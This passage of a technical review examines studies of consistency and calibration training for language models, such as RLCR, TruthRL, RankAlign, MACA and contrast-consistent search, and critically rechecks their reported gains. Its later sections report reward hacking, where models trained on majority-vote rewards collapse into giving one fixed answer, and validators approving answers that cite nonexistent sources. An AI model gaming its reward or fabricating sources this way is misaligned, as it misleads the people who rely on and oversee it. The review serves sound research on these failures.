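| GPQA | 39.5% | 0.60 | 41.5% | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 38.6% | 0.61 | 45.4% | 0.19 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 0.20 | 86.3% | 0.20 |
| Average | 53.9% | 0.46 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The average error fell by more than half, to below the untrained model's 0.40. The exception is CommonsenseQA, where RLCR looks much worse. Ordinary training had left the model 85 to 100% confident about everything, and on this dataset it happened to be right 91% of the time. But its confidence there contained no information about which answers were right, with an AUROC of 0.50 compared with 0.73 for RLCR.

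The RLCR model must have been mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA, since a calibration error of 0.30 is too large to come from overconfidence when 91% of answers are right. By the same reasoning, it was mostly overconfident on SimpleQA. Its confidence was lower on hard datasets than on easy ones, but not by enough. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on new tasks is often still high.

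Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty in the same way reduced its error on the new datasets only from 0.46 to 0.39, while the RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 0.26.

Calibration training, which trains on whether answers are correct, also made the model's judgments more consistent with one another. When a question has only one right answer, the confidences a model gives to different answers should add up to no more than 100%. RLCR's totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA. On other datasets they were often higher, though still closer to 100% than the ordinary model's. Training a model to be consistent, however, is not guaranteed to make it more truthful.

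### Rewarding abstention over error

A developer may only need the model to decline when it is likely to be wrong. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler reward: +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if p is above 50%. A comparison version gave −1 for both abstaining and wrong answers.

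They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on that and three other question sets. These are averages over all four for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | With retrieved documents: right / wrong | Without documents: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% / 54.1% | 32.1% / 53.1% |
| Right or wrong only | 52.2% / 47.7% | 36.7% / 63.3% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% / 18.8% | 31.0% / 20.5% |

With documents, TruthRL gave more right answers than the untrained model and about a third as many wrong ones. It got 70% of the questions it attempted right, compared with 41% before training. Without documents, its accuracy fell by about one point. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell further in that setting, from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers dropped from 61.4% to 12.9%.

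Llama also became more cautious on GSM8K, a quite different task. Its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7%, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%.

TruthRL defines truthfulness, its main measure, as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This doesn't measure whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and the main results don't include a calibration error. An abstention reward trains a model on only one threshold, so the model can learn whether its chance of being right is above or below 50% without learning to tell 60% from 95%.

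Damani and colleagues tested this with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Doubling those numbers and subtracting 1 gives TruthRL's reward. To measure confidence, they told the trained model not to abstain. Its calibration error was 0.31 on HotpotQA and 0.35 on the six new datasets, lower than with ordinary training but well above RLCR's 0.03 and 0.21. The models and training questions differed from those in TruthRL, so this is only indirect evidence about TruthRL.

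### Calibration before and after consistency training

A search found no studies that measured calibration before and after generator-validator training. Li and colleagues report consistency and accuracy, and Rodriguez and colleagues report correlation, AUROC and the accuracy of yes-or-no verdicts. Any of these measures can improve while calibration gets worse.

In consistency fine-tuning, the part of the loss that trains the verdict is a logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule. It pushes the validator's confidence towards the frequency of the labels in the training set, and those labels come from the model. If the validator accepts 100 similar answers, of which only 70 are right, all 100 enter the training set with the verdict "True", so training pushes its confidence towards 100% instead of 70%.

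A ranking loss has no such target, because it depends only on differences between scores. FLORA adds a term that trains verdicts on correct labels. This could improve calibration, but the improvement would come from the labels, not the agreement.

The missing measurement would be easy to make. A researcher could record P(True) for a few hundred labelled questions before and after consistency training, then compare the Brier score, calibration error and AUROC. If only the calibration error got worse, it would be worth checking whether a single temperature adjustment fixes it, as it did for the models Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022.

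## Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

Consistency training would be most useful on questions without an answer key, and those will often differ from the questions researchers have tested it on. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. A mild shift changes only the wording of the prompt. A larger one adds words or subjects missing from the training data, and a still larger one changes the task.

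A gain in agreement, accuracy or calibration can carry over to new tasks without the other two. If training taught a model to confirm whatever it had just answered, the model would become more consistent on any subject, including those where most of its answers are false. Many studies of transfer measure only agreement, so their results can't distinguish this habit from better judgement.

### New prompts and new words

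In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-2-2B to name the category a thing belongs to, using one pair of generator and validator prompts. They then tested it with three other pairs, with wordings such as "Is it the case that …" and "I love … and other …". The table gives the correlation between generator and validator scores before and after training.

| Prompts | All answers | Right answers only |
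|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 76.4 → 94.2 | 54.8 → 87.5 |
| Variant 1 | 78.0 → 92.0 | 51.9 → 84.0 |
| Variant 2 | 68.4 → 80.3 | 22.8 → 43.9 |
| Variant 3 | 53.6 → 76.6 | 21.8 → 57.0 |

Training raised agreement on every prompt variant, but the final level depended heavily on the wording. With variant 3, the trained model only reached the untrained model's level on the original prompts. With variant 2, the correlation among right answers was half that on the training prompts. Users phrase their questions in many ways, so they would get less agreement than the figure for the training prompts.

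Testing on new words reduced the gains less than testing on new prompts did. The dataset has only 44 categories, and a random split puts many of them in both the training set and the test set. The researchers reserved ten categories, including jewelry, vehicles and musical instruments, for the test set, and the correlation still rose from 81.8 to 92.3. In a stricter split, the training and test sets shared no items or categories, and the correlation rose from 75.9 to 93.3, almost as high as with the random split.

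Ordinary fine-tuning on right answers did much worse on the strict split. It raised the overall correlation from 75.9 to 82.2, but the correlation among right answers fell from 53.0 to 4.0. The generator and validator agreed more on which answers were right, but hardly at all on how to rank the right ones.

RankAlign also improved the ranking of wrong answers when the training data contained only right ones. For Gemma, the correlation among wrong answers rose from 45.1 to 71.4, compared with 89.0 when the training data included both. This is useful because many question sets list only right answers.

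All of these results measure agreement between the generator and the validator. The tests with new prompts and new words did not measure whether the generator's answers or the validator's verdicts became more accurate.

### New subjects, styles and question sets

Li and colleagues tested consistency fine-tuning further from its training data, again with Alpaca-30B. They trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on Natural Questions, trained it on 40 writing styles and tested it on 12 others, and trained it on harmful questions about some topics and tested it on others. The figures are percentages of consistent pairs:

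| Test | Before training | Self-training, no filter | Consistency fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 71.4 | 68.3 | 86.1 |
| New writing styles | 65.9 | 70.3 | 87.1 |
| New topics of harmful questions | 75.3 | 75.7 | 89.9 |

The average gain works out to 16.8 points, slightly more than the 15% that the paper reports. Self-training without the filter gained less than one point on average, so extra training alone doesn't explain the result.

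However, the test tasks differ less from the training tasks than it sounds. The paper treats each new writing style as a new task, but several test styles closely resemble training styles. The training styles included "inspirational", "witty", "optimistic" and "playful", and the test styles included "motivational", "wry", "positive" and "lighthearted". The main text gives "exaggerated" as an example of an unseen style, although the appendix lists it among the training styles.

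The harmful questions used in training covered topics such as race and the law, while those in the test covered topics such as the economy and the environment, but text-davinci-003 wrote all of them. The test topics also seem to have been easier, since Alpaca was consistent on them 75.3% of the time before training, compared with 51.6% on the original task.

The change from TriviaQA to Natural Questions is a better test, because different people wrote the questions for different purposes. But the validator still only had to choose between two of the model's own answers. On Natural Questions, the model preferred the answer it meant to be correct 86.1% of the time when it saw both. This doesn't measure how often it would accept that answer if shown alone, and with a true-or-false check, training had barely raised consistency even on TriviaQA.

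Li and colleagues report no accuracy for any of these new sets, but some of their validator tests help show whether the gains carry over, because they used text from outside the training procedure. For writing style, the validator compared positive and negative versions of reviews from Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses, and its accuracy rose from 75.4% to 85.3%. For harmful questions, it judged replies written by text-davinci-003, which the researchers chose partly so that the test would not resemble the training data too closely. Its accuracy rose from 85.7% to 96.7%, although self-training without a filter reached 91.4%.

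In both tests, the validator judged text written by people or other models, so a habit of confirming its own answers would not have helped. It therefore seems to have learned something about the judgement itself on these two tasks. Li and colleagues did not run a similar test of the generator, whose answers are what most users see.

FLORA, the later method by Rodriguez and colleagues, made Gemma-2-9b-it's generator better at ranking answers for categories absent from training, though ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels produced about 60% of that gain. The researchers trained and tested each model on the same task, so they did not measure whether the gains transfer to other tasks.

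### From one task to another

RankAlign did get such a test. The researchers trained two models on each of four tasks and measured the change in correlation on the other three. Each cell gives the change for Gemma-2-2B and then for Llama-3.2-3B, relative to the untrained model:

| Trained on | Hypernyms | Word substitution | LAMBADA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernyms | – | +13.4 / +11.8 | −10.9 / +0.5 | +19.7 / +11.9 |
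| Word substitution | +4.5 / +6.5 | – | +7.8 / +0.6 | +17.6 / +14.6 |
| LAMBADA | −6.8 / −0.6 | −26.5 / −5.7 | – | −21.4 / −15.5 |
| TriviaQA | −20.3 / −0.3 | −18.6 / +15.3 | +1.9 / −0.6 | – |

The LAMBADA and TriviaQA columns use the correlation among right answers, because those test sets contain no wrong ones. The other two columns use the correlation over all answers.

The paper's abstract describes the method as generalising well to tasks outside the training data. Of the 24 results on such tasks, 13 are improvements, two of them smaller than one point. The average change is −0.05 points, compared with an average gain of 31.8 points on the tasks the models trained on.

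That average combines a gain from two of the training tasks with a loss from the other two. Training on the word-meaning tasks (hypernyms and word substitution) improved 11 of 12 results, by 8.2 points on average. Training on LAMBADA or TriviaQA improved only 2 of 12, and the average change was −8.3 points. The abstract's description fits only the word-meaning tasks.

Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that LAMBADA and TriviaQA transferred poorly on Gemma but write that they did transfer on Llama. Their figures hardly support the claim about Llama. After training on LAMBADA, Llama got worse on all three other tasks. After training on TriviaQA, it got worse on two of three and clearly improved only on word substitution. It was only slightly worse on hypernyms, where the overall correlation fell by 0.3 points but rose within the right answers and within the wrong ones.

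Some of the losses are large enough to matter in practice. Training Gemma to be more consistent on TriviaQA cut its correlation on hypernyms (for example, that a poodle is a kind of dog) from 76.4 to 56.1. Such losses are not very surprising, since fine-tuning on unrelated facts can also weaken a model's recall of what it learned earlier.

It is unclear why the tasks differ. The researchers suggest that LAMBADA and TriviaQA are harder and less focused, which makes it difficult to change the model systematically. They also considered another possible cause, that the training data for these tasks contained only right answers. To test this, they had another model write wrong answers and trained again on a balanced set, but transfer hardly improved.

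A larger gain on the training task did not mean better results on other tasks. LAMBADA training raised the correlation on LAMBADA by more than 45 points in both models, far more than hypernym training raised it on hypernyms. Yet LAMBADA training had the worst effect on other tasks.

The researchers also measured accuracy for one pair of tasks, training models on word substitution and testing them on hypernyms. The table includes RankAlign-V2G, the variant that trains the generator to follow the validator.

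| Model | Measure | Untrained | RankAlign | RankAlign-V2G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Correlation | 76.4 | 80.9 | 76.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Validator's AUROC | 97.0 | 91.5 | 96.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Generator's mean reciprocal rank | 19.4 | 21.7 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Correlation | 78.5 | 85.0 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Validator's AUROC | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Generator's mean reciprocal rank | 9.7 | 9.4 | 14.1 |

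The paper describes accuracy in this test as similar to or higher than the untrained model's. That is fair for Llama, but Gemma's validator got clearly worse. It ranked the wrong answer above the right one in 8.5% of right-wrong pairs, up from 3% before training, even though it agreed more with the generator.

V2G had the opposite effect on Gemma. The generator ranked right answers noticeably higher on a task it had never trained on, while the correlation stayed the same. A developer who compared the two versions by correlation alone would have chosen the one with the worse validator and the smaller improvement in answers. But on Llama, ordinary fine-tuning on right answers raised the mean reciprocal rank to 15.5, slightly higher than V2G did, so aligning the two roles may have contributed little to the improvement.

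### From mathematics to science and common sense

Training on agreement between copies of a model has produced much larger reported gains. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, extend the idea of training on majority votes. Their method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment, or MACA, works as follows:

1. Three copies of a model answer the same question.
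2. Each copy reads the others' reasoning and answers again.
3. The most common final answer becomes the consensus.
4. Training makes the reasoning that led to the consensus more likely and the dissenting reasoning less likely, for example with DPO.

The method uses no correct answers and no validator, so it tests a different kind of consistency from the one between answers and checks. It depends on the majority being right more often than the minority. In a sample of 2,226 responses to 742 problems, 68.0% of the majority responses were correct, compared with 28.1% of the minority ones. Sorting responses by the probability the model gave them separated correct from incorrect ones much less well, with 51.5% of the high-probability responses correct and 33.2% of the low-probability ones.

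Samanta and colleagues trained small models on three mathematics datasets and tested two of them on other material. SVAMP contains reworded arithmetic problems, GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning. These are the accuracies before and after training on all three mathematics datasets together:

| Test | Qwen-2B | Llama-3B |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 48.3% → 76.0% | 71.3% → 78.4% |
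| GPQA | 0.5% → 16.8% | 0.7% → 11.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.8% → 63.4% | 53.0% → 64.0% |

The abstract reports gains of 16.3 points on GPQA and 11.6 on CommonsenseQA. The GPQA gain is for Qwen-2B, and the CommonsenseQA gain is for Llama-3B after training on MathQA alone.

The GPQA gain is weak evidence that the model became better at science. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so a model that scores 0.5% must be failing to give an answer the scoring program can read. The experiments limited every response to 256 tokens, and untrained models often reached that limit before finishing. In one example from the paper, the untrained model sets up an equation wrongly, starts again and stops mid-sentence.

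A model that guesses at random on GPQA whenever it finishes a response would score 0.5% if it finished 2% of its responses and 16.8% if it finished 67%. So the whole gain could come from finishing more often rather than from better answers. Finishing more often probably also explains much of Qwen-2B's jump on CommonsenseQA, since it seems unlikely that mathematics problems taught it that much common sense.

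The results for individual training sets are also what one would expect if the models had largely learned to give answers in the required form. MathQA is a multiple-choice test, and Samanta and colleagues used the same prompt for it as for GPQA and CommonsenseQA, with a single letter as the answer. For both models, training on MathQA alone helped more on those two tests than training on either of the other datasets alone. Qwen-2B, for instance, gained 54.0 points on CommonsenseQA after training on MathQA but only 19.8 after training on MATH, whose answers are numbers.

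Samanta and colleagues accept that their method works partly by rewarding good format, but attribute most of the gains to better reasoning. They report that the improvements persist without the length limit and without the compression they used to save memory. Llama-3B's results on SVAMP and CommonsenseQA are also more convincing than the GPQA results, because the model already answered most of those questions correctly before training. The 10-point gain on recent competition problems is less solid than it looks, since that test has 40 questions and the gain amounts to four of them.

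This is evidence that accuracy gains can carry over from one kind of reasoning problem to another, though by less than the largest figures suggest. Samanta and colleagues also found that training on correct answers instead of the consensus improved scores on the new tests about as much. Agreement was therefore a workable substitute for correct answers here, but the transfer doesn't seem to depend on agreement.

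### A verifier that helped on one test and not on the next

A training method can transfer badly to a new subject even when the model is both trained and tested on that subject. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, applied the same procedure to two benchmarks of questions about images, MathVista (mathematics) and MMMU (30 academic subjects). A learner model wrote four answers to each question, a separate Gemini model scored them, and DPO trained the learner to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one.

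On MathVista, the procedure worked. The accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B rose from 65.4% to 75.0% on the questions used for training, and from 65.0% to 73.0% on 300 questions it had not seen. On MMMU, Lin tried three learners with two verifiers each. These are the average changes in accuracy over the six combinations, in percentage points:

| Preferences chosen by | Questions used for training | 200 unseen questions |
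|---|---|---|
| Verifier | +3.5 | −1.4 |
| Verifier, confident choices only | +5.9 | +1.0 |
| Answer key | +6.7 | +0.8 |

Lin calls this *silent negative transfer* because a developer who looked only at the training questions would see a success. The developer could not have predicted the problem from the verifier's record on MathVista either.

The evidence for calling the result "negative" is fairly weak. More than half of the total loss comes from a single combination, in which accuracy fell by 4.9 points, and with 200 questions a change of one or two points can easily be chance. The result is better evidence that the gain failed to carry over than that training did harm.

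The verifier's mistakes explain only part of the problem. In the answer-key row, where correct answers determined the preferences, the gain still shrank from 6.7 points to 0.8 on new questions. Most of what a model learned from one set of MMMU questions did not help it on another, even when the preferences were correct.

Lin expresses the two causes as angles. Each training step moves the model's weights in some direction. Let g_V be the direction that the verifier's preferences produce, g_P the direction that correct preferences on the same questions would produce, and g_Q the direction that correct preferences on unseen questions would produce. Then

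F = cos(g_V, g_P) and T = cos(g_P, g_Q).

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. F is lower when the verifier makes mistakes, and T is lower when correct lessons apply only to the questions they came from. A small training step helps on unseen questions if the angle between g_V and g_Q is less than 90°. In the worst case the two angles add up, so a sufficient condition is

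arccos F + arccos T < 90°.

On MathVista, F was 0.76 and T was 0.78, or about 40.5° and 38.7°. The sum is 79°, which is below 90°, so the first steps were guaranteed to help. For one learner on MMMU, T was 0.31, or 72°. That leaves only 18° for the verifier's mistakes, so F would have to exceed 0.95 to guarantee a benefit. The cosine between g_V and g_Q was −0.13, so training pushed the model slightly in the wrong direction. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and checking it requires correct answers for both sets of questions.

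To fix this, Lin kept only pairs in which the verifier gave the preferred answer a score of at least 0.9. This raised the cosine for that same learner from −0.13 to 0.22, and it improved accuracy on unseen questions in all six combinations compared with using every pair. The gain depended on the verifier's confidence in the preferred answer. As Lin raised the minimum score for one learner, the share of preferred answers that were correct rose from 52% to 87%. Selecting pairs with a large difference between the two scores instead lowered that share to 47%, because an answer can score far above a terrible one and still be wrong.

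The verifier in these experiments was a separate commercial model, so its mistakes did not come from the learner's weights. A model that checks itself would face both problems Lin describes and would also tend to approve its own misconceptions.

### Validators on unsolved questions

A developer might still hope to choose a validator using questions with known answers, then apply it to questions without them. Nie and colleagues tried this by choosing validators on Humanity's Last Exam and applying them to unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

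The researchers first applied the same models and prompts, unchanged, to 30 Stack Exchange questions that did have accepted answers. The pattern of accuracy closely matched the one on Humanity's Last Exam, and the models were again better at checking answers than at producing them. This is encouraging, but 30 questions is a small test, and the researchers had also used them to guide the design of the validators.

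They then used their three-stage o3 validator on answers to 500 unsolved questions. It accepted 144 answers from various models. Human reviewers could judge 91 of these and found 10, or 11%, correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, 31% of the answers the same validator accepted had been correct. A common fault in the accepted answers was citing sources that do not exist.

The validator may have been just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones despite the drop from 31% to 11%. On Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 34% of right answers and about 11% of wrong ones, a figure calculated from its other scores. Acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about three. If only 4% of the models' answers to the unsolved questions were right, the same factor would make 11% of the accepted answers right, which is the share the reviewers found.

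So the validator may have told right answers from wrong ones as well as before, while its approval became much less reliable because right answers were rarer. A developer who trained a model on the accepted answers would have trained it mostly on wrong answers. To predict this, the developer would need to estimate how often the generator is right on the new questions, which is hard without labels.

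### Calibration on new tasks

Good ranking tends to carry over to new tasks better than good calibration does. P(IK) forecasts trained on trivia could still rank questions from other tasks, to some extent, by how likely the model was to answer correctly, but the probabilities were often far off. RLCR halved the average calibration error on new datasets, but the error was still not small.

*CALIBER* (2026) reports similar results for a method that calibrates a model's confidence both before and after it reasons. Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters were trained on mathematics and then tested on other subjects. The 7-billion-parameter model's calibration consistently improved on GPQA and TriviaQA. The results on SimpleQA are harder to interpret because every method got only about 5% of the questions right, which leaves few correct answers to base estimates on.

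*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports a more severe failure. A model trained to use software tools answered chemistry questions with 36.7% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.599. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 97%. Training with confidence targets based on the model's own sampled attempts reduced the error to 0.358, which is still large. Continuing the training on chemistry reduced it to 0.126, so almost half of the total reduction came only after the training data included the new subject.

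None of these methods trains a model to agree with its own checks. The closest evidence on consistency training comes from *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), which studies guard models, the classifiers that decide whether a chatbot's response is safe. Training them to give the same verdict on paraphrases of a response improved their accuracy and reduced their calibration error by up to 40%, although calibration was not a goal of the training.

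A verdict that changes with the wording of a response contains noise, and removing that noise can improve calibration without labels. Making the generator and validator agree might help in the same way when they differ by chance, but not when both already make the same mistake, because then there is no noise to remove.

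## When a model agrees with itself and is wrong

The main objection to consistency training is that it rewards agreement equally whether the generator drops a false answer or the validator learns to accept it. A small calculation shows which outcome to expect.

Suppose a question has one true and one false candidate answer. Let g be the probability that the generator gives the true one, and v the probability that the validator favours the true one. If the two choices are independent, they agree with probability

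A = gv + (1 − g)(1 − v).

Replacing g with 1 − g and v with 1 − v leaves A unchanged, so a model that is right 90% of the time in both roles gets the same score as one that is wrong 90% of the time in both. Training that raises A changes g in proportion to 2v − 1 and v in proportion to 2g − 1, so each role moves towards the answer the other favours. If g is 0.3 and v is 0.6, the generator moves towards the true answer, but the validator moves towards the false one twice as fast, and both end up certain of the false answer. With equal step sizes, both end up with the true answer whenever g + v is greater than 1, as when g is 0.45 and v is 0.6.

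Real training adjusts shared weights instead of two separate numbers, so it won't follow this rule exactly. But the rule suggests why consistency training might correct scattered mistakes and entrench popular ones. On a popular misconception, g is low, and v is often low too, since models are weak at checking their own answers to such questions. Holding the validator fixed keeps v from falling, but the generator still moves toward the wrong answer if v starts below 0.5.

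### Searching a model's activations for truth

Researchers met the same problem in a method that doesn't train the language model at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read what a model knows from its internal activations, without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

1. Turn each yes-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
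2. Record the model's activations for each statement, then subtract the average for all the "Yes" statements or all the "No" statements, so that the final word matters less.
3. Train a simple probe that converts the activations into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" statements are true.

For each question, the probe's loss is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term keeps a probe from minimizing the loss by giving 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Swapping the two values also gives 0.05, so the loss doesn't determine which statement is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe with both assignments of true and false and reported the higher accuracy, though they also outlined a way to choose between the assignments without labels.

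Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with their answers rebalanced to an even split, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when a prompt began with wrongly answered questions. In UnifiedQA, the model most affected, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations therefore contained information about the right answers that the model's outputs did not reflect.

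Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies these consistency conditions. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would. Let h be 1 if a question contains an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has a loss of 0, although its output has nothing to do with truth.

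Their second theorem applies to any probe, including a truthful one. Replacing every probability p with 1 − p on any set of questions reverses the probe's answers to those questions but does not change a symmetrical version of the loss.

The theorems show that such probes exist but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They took film reviews, which a probe should classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

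In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In another version, Alice always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answers to new questions about companies, even though the prompt did not state her view on them. The probes differed from one another only in their random starting values.

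The distraction in these experiments was deliberate, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the first Alice probe may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. But the accuracy of probes on TruthfulQA also varied when the researchers changed the instructions without adding a distraction. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS relies on knowledge being the most prominent feature left after the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, which may not be the case.

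Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model contains so few truth-like features that a researcher could list them and pick the right one. Representing what many different people believe, including political groups and followers of various superstitions, helps a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs can be logically consistent, so adding more logical conditions might not single out the model's own knowledge.

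*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization, a later attempt to make agreement informative. The method searches for a set of labels that are *mutually predictable*, meaning that the model can predict each example's label well when it sees the other labelled examples. Giving every example the same label would make prediction trivial, so the method also penalises logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the chosen labels.

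An unsupervised method matched training on the reference labels on TruthfulQA, on checking solutions to GSM8K problems and on judging how helpful replies are. So unsupervised methods can work despite the symmetry between truth and falsehood. In a pretrained model, the true labelling may be the most coherent one.

The method fails when the concept is not already prominent in the model. It did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues used it to label poems according to an arbitrary preference for ones about the sun. It also fails on long inputs, because the model has to see many examples at once. Labels based on what most people believe could also be mutually predictable, so success on some tasks doesn't guarantee that the method finds the truth on others. Canavan and colleagues found that no technique they tested was reliable on every dataset, which is a reason to take this concern seriously.

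### Long training on majority answers

Unlike a misleading probe, training on agreement changes the model. The clearest evidence of prolonged training's effects comes from majority voting, where the agreement is among a model's samples rather than between its answers and checks.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Each step used new votes from the current model, so the model being trained also supplied the labels.

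At first this worked well. Average accuracy on competition problems outside the training data roughly doubled at its peak, whichever of three problem sets the researchers used for training. Training on two of the sets produced a peak about as high as rewarding correct answers did. On DAPO, the third and hardest set, the peak was 75% of the final performance reached by rewarding correct answers.

On DAPO, the accuracy of the model trained on votes peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At 16 problems a step, it had seen 6,400 to 9,600 of the 17,398 problems by then, so the decline began before it finished one pass through the data. The model trained on correct answers kept improving slowly past this point. On MATH, an easier set, the model trained on votes also collapsed, after more than two passes.

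The reward suddenly rose as accuracy fell. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. This earns the maximum reward because when every sample gives the same answer, every sample matches the majority.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions with the same kind of reward. One question asked for the amount of sucrose in a solution, and another for the maximum speed of a wheel. The model worked out the right answers, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k, but training had taught it to give 0 as its final answer to both, which earned full reward.

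Training on votes can also fail on individual questions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1. If a model gives the right answer 35% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, enough training would make it give the wrong one every time. This error is harder to notice than a model answering 0 to every question.

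A model can agree with itself almost completely and still be accurate. When Shafayat and colleagues trained their model on just the 30 problems of a competition, without the solutions, it settled on a single answer to nearly every problem and its accuracy stayed high. They suspect that a small set leaves little to learn once each answer is settled, whereas training on a constant supply of new problems rewards a shortcut that works on all of them. Agreement was also almost complete in the model that collapsed, so a developer could not have used it to tell the two models apart.

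Some of the early gains may come from something other than the information in the votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled, and cites studies in which gains came from meaningless rewards or from test questions in the training data.

Consistency fine-tuning is less likely to collapse in this way because each round starts from the original model. Even so, accuracy fell on some tasks in later rounds.

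### Labels, drift and easier problems

Pres and colleagues accept that a model can satisfy a consistency objective in useless ways, such as by giving answers so cautious that they never contradict each other. Besides joint training with an ordinary objective, they suggest applying consistency training after other training, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

A drift penalty may not be enough to prevent collapse. Shafayat and colleagues normally included one in their voting experiments, with a weight of 0.001, and the collapse still happened. A heavier penalty should keep the model closer to its starting point, but it would also make the model's initial mistakes harder to correct. In the Consensus Game, the penalty that prevented arbitrary agreements also kept the players from overturning a strong initial preference for a falsehood.

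Keeping the labels fixed worked better. The researchers had the original model vote once on every problem, then trained on the stored winning answers. Training became much more stable, and the results were about as good. The model could no longer raise its reward by changing the labels, though any wrong majority answer stayed in the training set.

Holding back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, also helped and was enough to identify when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out test, so a developer would not need labels from each subject. But all of these tests were in mathematics, so it is less clear that a peak there would show when to stop training on other subjects, such as medicine.

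The paper's remaining remedy does not require correct answers. The researchers trained only on the third of DAPO problems where the original model's votes agreed most. Three passes through these problems, or roughly 1,100 steps, caused no collapse, and the final model performed about as well as one trained on all of DAPO with correct answers. We would expect this if the majority is usually right on easy problems. Selecting problems this way would not protect against a misconception, because the votes may agree just as strongly on a wrong answer.

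Rephrasing the questions may also help. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of three Qwen models' majority votes fell sharply during ordinary vote-based training but stayed stable when training also used rephrased questions. Rephrasing is more likely to remove mistakes caused by particular wording than false beliefs, which will probably lead to the same wrong answer however the question is phrased.

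None of these experiments tests the other proposal by Pres and colleagues, which is to train on consistency and labelled data together. FLORA comes closest, and its validators mostly kept or improved their accuracy. However, labels prevent the worst outcomes only on questions similar to the labelled ones, and consistency training is meant to help on the others.

### When self-improvement stops

Even without a collapse, a model cannot keep improving forever by learning from its own checks. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) model how the improvement slows down in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*. Their *solver* is the model giving one answer. As the *verifier*, the same model writes several answers, scores them, discards the low-scoring ones and keeps the most probable of the rest after adjusting for length. Training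 teaches the solver to give the answers the verifier keeps.

Let U_s be the solver's average uncertainty, measured as the negative log-probability of its answers, and let U_v be the same quantity for the answers the verifier keeps. Lower values count as greater capability. The gap is G = U_s − U_v, and the theory assumes that it drives both roles:

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b) and dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b).

Here t is training time, and α, β, k and b are constants estimated from the data. The solver improves faster than the verifier, so α is larger than β and the gap shrinks. As it shrinks, improvement slows, and it stops when G reaches b/k. If G₀ is the gap at the start, the solver's total improvement is

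[α/(α − β)] × (G₀ − b/k).

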